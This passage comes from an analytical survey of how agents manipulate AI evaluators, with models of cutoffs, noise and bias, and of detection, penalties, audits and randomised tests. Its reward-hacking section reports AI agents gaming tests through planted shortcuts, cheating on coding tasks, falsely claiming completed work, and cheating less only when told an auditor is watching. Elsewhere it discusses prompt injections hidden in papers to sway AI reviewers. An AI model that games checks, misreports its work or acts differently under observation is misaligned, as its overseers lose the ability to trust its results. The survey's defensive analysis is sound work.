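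The theoretical agent in this study gains from every increase in score, not only from crossing a pass mark. For the simple rules that Xie and colleagues used, its best effort is therefore the same however far it starts from the cutoff. The simulated people started at different distances from the cutoff, but the study does not report whether the models advised more effort for those further away, or no effort for those with no hope of reaching it. Sorting the existing answers by starting score would show this.

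### From a cutoff to a slope

With a reach of 2, perfect agents all manipulate at a gap of 1.99 and none do at 2.01, but people are less exact. In a field experiment in Kenya, cited by Jagadeesan and colleagues, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight paid participants if an app classified them as high earners. Participants who saw the app's formula tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. Those who did not see it often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction.

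In Jagadeesan and colleagues' noisy model, each agent responds perfectly to a pass mark that it misjudges by a random error η. An agent with gap g and reach R manipulates if

0 < g + η ≤ R,

but passes only if

0 ≤ η ≤ R − g.

An agent that underestimates the mark stops too early and fails, while one that overestimates it by too much gives up. The table applies this to the running example, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5.

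| Gap | Agents who manipulate | Agents who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% | 50% |
| 1 | 95% | 48% |
| 1.5 | 84% | 34% |
| 2 | 50% | 0 |
| 2.5 | 16% | 0 |
| 3 | 2% | 0 |

The share of agents who try to reach the target score falls gradually around the cutoff because agents with the same gap estimate its size differently. At a gap of 2, half of them think the target score is within reach. At 2.5, only those who underestimate the gap by at least half a point still try.

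Against these noisy agents, pass marks of 5, 6 and 7 give 92%, 92% and 88% correct verdicts, and the best mark is 5 instead of 7. When quality is evenly spread, raising the mark helps only while work of quality 5 is more likely to pass than fail. That is never the case here, because half the agents aim too low.

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove a broader version for any agents who never spend more than acceptance is worth and never do worse when the mark falls. Under mild conditions, the most accurate mark for these agents is no higher than for perfect agents, and it places no greater burden on deserving agents. In their simulations, the best mark fell further as the noise grew. A weakness of the model is that its agents do not allow for their own errors. An author unsure of the mark would probably aim above the best guess, which would let more manipulation succeed but also raise the cost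 of each attempt.

Another common model, the logit quantal response, puts the noise in the choice instead of the target. Agents know the mark, and manipulate with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−λ(benefit − cost))),

where a higher λ means fewer mistakes. With λ at 4 and a cost of 0.5 per point, 88% of agents manipulate at a gap of 1, 50% at 2 and 12% at 3. This is also a slope, but everyone who manipulates now passes, so the best mark stays at 7, where 93% of verdicts are correct. An evaluator therefore needs to know what kind of mistakes agents make, as well as how many.

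Under a flat cost, this kind of noise doesn't make the rate of manipulation vary with the gap, because every agent below the mark faces the same choice. It does make the switch from manipulating to not manipulating, at a cost of 1, more gradual. With λ at 4, 31% of agents below the mark still manipulate at a flat cost of 1.2, which would deter every agent that chose without noise. Estimating λ for a language model is difficult because, according to *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), the estimate mixes the model's preferences with the randomness set by its temperature.

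Some agents may never manipulate. *AgentDecept* (2026) put AI agents under pressure to finish tasks and found no deception by Claude Opus 5 in the runs with a clear verdict, a little by GPT-6 Astra and the most by Gemini 3.1 Pro. If some agents in the running example never manipulate, whatever their quality, and the rest respond perfectly to costs, the best mark is 7 when less than half of the agents never manipulate and 5 when more than half never do.

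A mixed population also creates a problem for an evaluator that keeps resetting its passing mark to fit the latest submissions. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that if any nonzero share of agents never manipulates and the rest respond perfectly, no stable mark exists, and the evaluator swings between a low mark and a high one. A stable mark exists again if noisy agents replace the perfect ones.

### Loss aversion and long shots

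The errors in these models are random. Lv and colleagues instead model systematic biases, taken from psychologists' work on how people judge risks.

The first is loss aversion, which in their main experiments makes losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains. If manipulation costs in the running example were just multiplied by 2.25, the reach would shrink from 2 to 0.89. A pass mark of 7 would then reject good work of quality up to 6.11, which is 11% of all submissions, and the right mark would be 5.89.

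The second bias, overrating small chances, has the opposite effect. On GPT-5.4, injections raised low-scoring papers to 8 in 1.8% of cases. Under Lv and colleagues' formula with its default setting, an author with this bias would treat that chance as 5.6%, and so would spend about three times as much on an attempt as someone who judged the odds correctly. Loss aversion would cancel most of the difference if it also applied to the cost.

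The third is that people judge their standing in coarse steps and compare outcomes with a personal reference point. Lv and colleagues give the example of loan applicants who make small adjustments if they feel just short of the threshold and give up if they feel far below it. Such agents would manipulate less as the gap grew even if the cost stayed the same, so a fall in manipulation at large gaps does not by itself prove that the cost rises with the gap.

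In tests on six datasets, simulated agents with these biases reduced the accuracy of a classifier designed for perfect agents by 5 to 8 percentage points. A classifier designed for the biases did 9 to 13 points better against the same agents, but lost up to 3 points on three of the datasets when agents were perfect. Lv and colleagues built the simulated agents on the same theory as the classifier, so these gains depend on the evaluator having identified the right biases. The tests don't show whether language models share them. Arghal and colleagues attribute the pessimism of gpt-oss-120b, which looks a little like loss aversion, to wrong estimates rather than a dislike of losses.

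### Experiments that come close to varying the gap

The Confidence Game varies trust and the weight on the future, but not the gap, because the truth about a hard task is always 15% and the only other report is 85%. The closest test of the gap's effect comes from research on reward hacking, a broader category than altering what an evaluator reads, in which an agent gets a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in three puzzle games, each with five levels of difficulty. Five models played every version ten times. In most cases, they used the shortcuts more often as the game got harder.

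A harder game widens the gap between what the model can do honestly and what it needs to win, but the shortcut takes about the same work at every level, so the cost is roughly flat by design. When the cost is also low, a perfect agent would take the shortcut whenever it expected to lose without it. That happens more often in harder games, so the rise in shortcut use fits the theory. But the test cannot show whether a cost that grew with the gap would deter the models when the gap was large.

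Other tests of reward hacking had similar results. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), agents cheated less on machine learning tasks when larger datasets made honest work easier, and *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that more models tended to try cheating on harder programming tasks. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey et al., 2026) identified a possible mechanism, a pattern of internal activity in three models that strengthens as failures accumulate. Moderately suppressing it reduced cheating in one of them, Qwen3.6-27B.

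Roth and colleagues also varied the stakes and how hard the shortcuts were to find. The models cheated less when shortcuts were harder to find, as the theory predicts. Higher stakes should have increased cheating, but telling the models that they would be replaced if they lost made little difference, and the Claude and Gemini models cheated less. Agents also sometimes misreport their work when the gap is zero. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that all five models it tested made some false claims about completed work even on tasks where they had earned full marks.

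Models differ just as much in how they respond to the risk of getting caught. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a note that a human auditor reviewed every file change cut cheating by Kimi K3 from 95% to 43%, while DeepSeek and Qwen models did not respond to it. Some models manipulate more than is in their own interest. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) told language models acting as merchants to exploit the small amount of dishonesty that a reputation system tolerates. They exceeded that amount by so much that their reputations collapsed, whereas an agent that calculated perfectly would have stayed just inside the limit.

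## How an evaluator can raise the cost of manipulation

A prompt injection that always works at a flat cost F defeats any pass mark as long as F is below the benefit of 1. The evaluator can try to raise F above 1. Restyling, at 0.5 per point, is then the only worthwhile way to manipulate the score, and a pass mark of 7 makes every verdict correct. Alternatively, the evaluator can make manipulation cost more for worse papers, so that its cost again rises with the gap between true quality and target score.

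A partial success helps more in the second case. Raising F from 0.3 to 0.9 changes no verdict under a pass mark, but even a moderate slope keeps out the worst papers.

### What it takes to deter an injection

Without detection, an author who has no other way to pass gains from an injection when its success rate r times the benefit exceeds F. If the evaluator detects the injection with probability d and imposes a penalty, the expected loss is F plus d times the penalty. The author has no reason to try when

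F + d × penalty ≥ r × benefit.

Li, Xiong and colleagues report a 71% success rate for injections on Gemini-3-Flash. In Wanjura and colleagues' test, three frontier models mentioned the injection in their comments in 1.4% of trials. If F is close to zero, the penalty has to be at least 0.71/0.014, or about 51, times the benefit. This figure is only illustrative, because it combines two studies that used different models, papers and injections. The 1.4% also covers only unprompted remarks by graders, and a tool built to find injections should do better.

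The condition assumes that an author caught manipulating the evaluator is penalized but keeps the acceptance. If detection also cancels the acceptance, the required penalty falls only from 51 to 50.

| Success rate of the injection | Penalty needed at 1.4% detection | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% (Gemini-3-Flash) | 51 | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| 8% (GPT-5-mini) | 5.7 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 1.8% (GPT-5.4) | 1.3 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

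Switching to a model that ignores embedded instructions therefore does as much to hinder manipulation as a large improvement in detection. It also does very little harm to honest authors. Those most likely to be harmed are people who write about prompt injection and quote examples, if the model marks down any paper containing an instruction. The main objection is that an author who can test several injections in private may still find one that works.

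### What conferences can take away

ICLR's 2026 policy treats an injection that produces a favourable AI review as collusion between author and reviewer, which violates the conference's code of ethics. Inserting one counts as attempted collusion even if it fails. The conference may reject the authors' submissions and also holds the reviewer responsible. Making reviewers liable lowers r as well, since an injection has no effect on a reviewer who reads the paper. The year before, ICML used the harsher term "scientific misconduct" for such prompts in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, even though it had forbidden its reviewers to use language models for their reviews.

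ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* lets the conference reject every submission by an offending paper's authors, even if some of them didn't know about the injection. ICML may also name violators to other conferences and journals that ask. NeurIPS (2026) also prohibits injections, and its penalties for collusion include rejecting all of an author's papers, informing the author's institution and imposing sanctions at future conferences.

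Even the most prolific author has far fewer than 51 acceptances to lose at one conference. ICLR limits each author to 20 submissions for 2027, and no author had more than 20 papers accepted in 2026. The expected loss is smaller still, because many of an author's submissions would have been rejected anyway. ICLR accepted 27.4% of valid submissions in 2026, and at that rate an author with 19 other papers would lose about 5 acceptances. That loss deters an injection with a 71% success rate only if the chance of detection is at least 14%.

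At the conference, an author with a single submission can lose only an undeserved acceptance. If the injection costs 0.01, detection has to work almost 99% of the time to deter this author. Career damage could be much worse than losing a few acceptances, so sharing names and informing employers may deter manipulation more than rejecting papers does.

Conferences impose penalties on a large scale. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, reports that ICML rejected 497 papers in 2026, about 2% of all submissions, because 506 reviewers had broken its rules on language models. The penalties were for reviewers' conduct, not for injections by authors. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, the organisers had added hidden prompts to every submission and identified hundreds of reviewers that way.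 A tool that looks for authors' injections has to run before the organisers add their own prompts, or it will flag papers by honest authors.

Honest authors bear the cost of false accusations. If the evaluator wrongly accuses a share f of them and sets the penalty just high enough to deter an injection that costs nothing, each honest author loses on average

r × benefit × f/d.

With f at 0.1%, r at 71% and d at 1.4%, this burden comes to 0.05, a quarter of what deserving authors spend on average under a pass mark of 7. It shrinks if injections succeed less often or if the evaluator makes fewer false accusations for each true one, and it grows if the penalty is larger than deterrence requires.

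ICML's rule also punishes co-authors who did nothing wrong. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues defend these "cascading" rejections because they give heads of research groups a reason to check the papers with their names on them. Such checks may well catch injections before submission, but a junior author on an unrelated paper by the same group leader has no way to check the paper that broke the rule.

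### Detectors that authors can work around

A severe penalty adds little to the cost of manipulation if detection is easy to avoid. If an author can avoid detection at an extra cost of e, manipulation never costs more than F + e, however large the penalty.

*LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) studies this problem for detectors of AI-written text. Many institutions penalize writing with a language model, although doing so is not in itself manipulation. In the paper's model, a text has several attributes, and the detector flags it if one of them, such as the number of stock phrases, exceeds a threshold. Writers know the threshold and weigh quality, effort and the penalty when they choose how much of the work to give to the language model and how much to edit the result.

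The detector either reduces the attribute it looks for or leaves it unchanged. But it can lead some authors to use the language model more, however severe the penalty. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, the author's own draft also contains some stock phrases, so the detector flags both drafts.

| | Author's own draft | Model's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the arguments | 5 | 5.7 |
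| Loss of quality from stock phrases | 1 | 2 |
| Value without a detector | 4 | 3.7 |
| Cost of editing the phrases out | 1.6 | 2.05 |
| Value with a detector, after editing | 3.4 | 3.65 |

The author prefers the draft with fewer stock phrases unless there is a detector. In that case, the author has to edit either draft, and so chooses the model's for its better arguments.

This cannot happen if editing is impossible, or if the detector looks for an attribute that makes the text better. Even then, the detector can lower the quality of some authors' work, because they give up a model that would have helped them. The theorems show that such authors can exist, but not how common they are. They also assume that editing is equally hard whoever wrote the text.

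Jagadeesan and colleagues looked for signs of this behaviour in abstracts of computer science preprints. Among the 100 words whose frequency changed most, many more style words rose and then fell between 2022 and 2025 than in any of the eight earlier three-year windows. Authors may have removed words that sounded like AI, but newer models may also use these words less.

NeurIPS used such a detector in 2026 on its track for position papers, which had to be substantially written by people. It rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%, and asked for evidence that another 123 had followed the rule. The evidence included a version history with a draft from before any AI editing, so an honest author who kept no drafts could have the paper rejected. To check for false accusations, the organisers ran the detector on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, before ChatGPT, and it did not flag as much as half of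 the text in any of them. This suggests that false accusations are rare, but the result is still compatible with a false positive rate of nearly 2%.

### Audits that catch larger gaps more often

Independent evidence can again make manipulation harder as the gap between true quality and target score grows, because a worse paper needs more misrepresentation, which leaves more to find. ICLR checked the references in its 2026 submissions against bibliographic databases and a web search. If such a check has a 10% chance of catching each invented reference, it has a 41% chance of catching at least one in a paper with five and an 88% chance in a paper with twenty.

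The same idea works for scores. Suppose the evaluator sends a tenth of papers to a human marker whose marks have a random error with a standard deviation of 1. It penalizes the author if the AI score exceeds the human mark by more than 2. The penalty, including the lost acceptance, is 20 times the benefit. The injection costs nothing and lifts any paper exactly to the pass mark of 5.

| Gap | Chance that an audit flags the paper | Expected penalty |
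|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest) | 2% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.32 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 84% | 1.68 |
| 4 | 98% | 1.95 |

The audit limits a free injection to a reach of 2, which raises the share of correct verdicts from 50% to 80%. The marker doesn't have to recognize the injection or be told that injections exist. The audit also works against restyling.

Auditing works poorly against small gaps, since no marker can tell a 4.9 from a 5. Doubling the penalty would reduce the gap that manipulation can close only from 2 to 1.3, and would also double the expected penalty for honest authors. Raising the pass mark to 7 would backfire, because authors of acceptable papers would then have to use injections to pass and risk the penalty. An evaluator could audit for large gaps and also use a detector that looks for the injection itself.

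The main objection to the audit is that the AI evaluator may overrate a paper that nobody manipulated. Its author would then look like a manipulator, and if the evaluator favours a certain style, the audit would repeatedly flag people who write that way. ICLR's reference check similarly often flagged real references, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. At least three people therefore reviewed each flagged paper, and authors could appeal. This protects honest authors but takes a lot of work at a conference with almost 20,000 submissions.

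### When the evaluator can see how much agents falsify

Perez-Richet and Skreta consider an evaluator that can observe the agent's falsification strategy perfectly. If the evaluator could also commit to rejecting everything whenever it saw falsification, every verdict would be correct. They study the harder case, in which whoever receives the test result makes the best decision at the time and may therefore still approve work after seeing falsification.

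Suppose a company submits 100 pieces of work, 30 good and 70 bad. The evaluator gains 1 for accepting a good piece and loses 1 for accepting a bad one, so it accepts a group of submissions if at least half are good. The company can falsify bad pieces for free, and the evaluator sees how many it falsifies but not which ones.

A test that reports only "good" or "bad" is useless here. The company passes off 30 of the bad pieces as good. The evaluator knows this, but half of the 60 pieces labelled "good" really are good, so it has no reason to reject them. It approves all 60 and gains nothing on balance.

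Adding a third signal changes this. Good work now gets a high signal two thirds of the time and a middle one otherwise. Bad work gets a middle signal one seventh of the time and a low one otherwise. The table shows the average number of pieces with each signal.

| Signal | Company honest | 30 bad pieces falsified |
|---|---|---|
| High | 20 good, 0 bad | 20 good, 20 bad |
| Middle | 10 good, 10 bad | 10 good, 15.7 bad |
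| Low | 0 good, 60 bad | 0 good, 34.3 bad |

If the company is honest, the middle group is just good enough to approve, and the company gets 40 approvals. Falsifying even one bad piece makes that group less than half good, so the evaluator rejects the whole group. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this a devaluation of the signal. To make up the loss, the company would have to falsify 30 bad pieces, which would only bring it back to 40 approvals, so it gains nothing by falsifying. The evaluator approves all 30 good pieces and 10 bad ones, and this result is worth two thirds as much to the evaluator as perfect verdicts.

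With only two levels of quality, the best possible test has a continuous range of passing signals. Each increase in falsification turns another passing signal into a failing one, so the implicit cost keeps growing. Even when falsification is free, this test is worth at least half as much as perfect verdicts. Perez-Richet and Skreta calculate that a test with three signals achieves at least 80% of the best test's value. When falsification is free, an evaluator can learn something only by making it observable, because no test is informative if the falsification is also hidden.

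They also combine devaluation with the strict standard from their Theorem 1. In the earlier example, quality runs from 0 to 8 and manipulation costs 0.1 per point, and the best rule for hidden manipulation achieved half the value of perfect verdicts. If the evaluator can observe manipulation, a three-signal test can come arbitrarily close to 82% of that value. The test approves all acceptable work, rejects everything below 2, and approves the rest with a probability of about 18%. If manipulation were free, the 82% would fall only to 67%.

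When quality has two levels, honest agents bear no cost, because good work always passes unaltered. In the combined test, agents with good work still have to push their scores to the top of the scale.

The mechanism's weak point is its assumption that the evaluator observes falsification perfectly. Perez-Richet and Skreta expect devaluation to survive imperfect detection but do not model it, and graders that mention 1.4% of injections fall far short of perfect observation. The mechanism also needs an agent with many submissions, such as a company or an AI system that produces work in bulk. A signal loses value as the agent falsifies a larger share of its bad work, and an evaluator cannot observe that share from an author's single paper.

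### Tests that agents cannot predict

An evaluator can also keep part of the test secret until agents have committed themselves. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this for benchmarks, the sets of tasks on which developers compare AI models. The evaluator wants models that do well on all the tasks that matter to society, but does not know all of those tasks. The paper proves that for any fixed set of tasks the evaluator publishes, there are cases in which the developer concentrates on that set and society gets a worse model than it could have had.

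Their remedy is to score the model on one task drawn at random after the developer has finished. The developer then does best by preparing for every task it thinks might come up, including some that the evaluator has never heard of. Society's loss is at most

4B × TV,

where B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on a task. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the developer's beliefs about the test are from the tasks' real importance, on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss can never exceed B anyway, so the guarantee is informative only when TV is below a quarter.

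A score based on one task is very noisy, and honest developers are subject to that noise. Drawing k tasks divides the variance by about k but shows the developer more of the test in each round. If the developer starts with correct beliefs and there are N tasks, the bound after t rounds is 4B × kt/(kt + N). With 1,000 tasks, the bound stops being informative after 33 rounds if the evaluator draws 10 tasks each time, and after 3 rounds if it draws 100. Drawing ten times as many tasks makes scores about three times as precise, but the bound stops being informative in about a tenth as many rounds. Truong and colleagues find that the evaluator can eventually restore good incentives by continually adding new kinds of tasks, but not by drawing fresh samples from the same distribution.

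Developers in this model improve at the tasks they prepare for, so the results concern neglected abilities rather than falsified inputs. The idea partly carries over to an AI grader. If the grader draws one of five criteria at random, an author who restyles a paper for all five has five times as much work to do. An injection that raises every mark at once avoids this extra work. Drawing the grading model at random may help more. An injection that works 71% of the time on one of four equally likely models, and never on the others, succeeds only 18% of the time.

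### Rules that change next year's costs

So far, the evaluator has responded to manipulation costs that its scoring rule does not affect. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026) point out in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* that the current rule can change future costs. For example, when American colleges made admission tests optional during the pandemic, demand and prices for test preparation fell, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities.

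Their model has two stages with different applicants. The evaluator knows what it costs the first group to change each input and announces a set of weights. These weights determine a range of possible costs for the second group. The evaluator doesn't know the second group's actual costs when it chooses the first weights, so it plans for the worst case, but it learns them before choosing the second weights. Costs depend on distance in both stages, as in Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's model, and manipulation never changes an applicant's true quality.

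Alhanouti and colleagues compared this evaluator with one that ignores the effect of its weights on later costs, using synthetic data and simulations based on college admissions. The forward-looking evaluator did somewhat worse in the first stage but better overall. Part of the gain came from influencing costs so that the second group manipulated less. Honest applicants in the first group are worse off, because the evaluator judges them by a less accurate rule to benefit later applicants.

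The main difficulty is predicting how costs will respond to what the grader rewards. If it rewards a certain style, coaching in that style might become more expensive as demand for tutors rises, or new software might supply the style for almost nothing. Alhanouti and colleagues assume a particular form for this response and acknowledge that real costs may not fit it. Their approach also works by changing the cost per unit of change, so it can make restyling more expensive but does not affect the flat cost of an injection.
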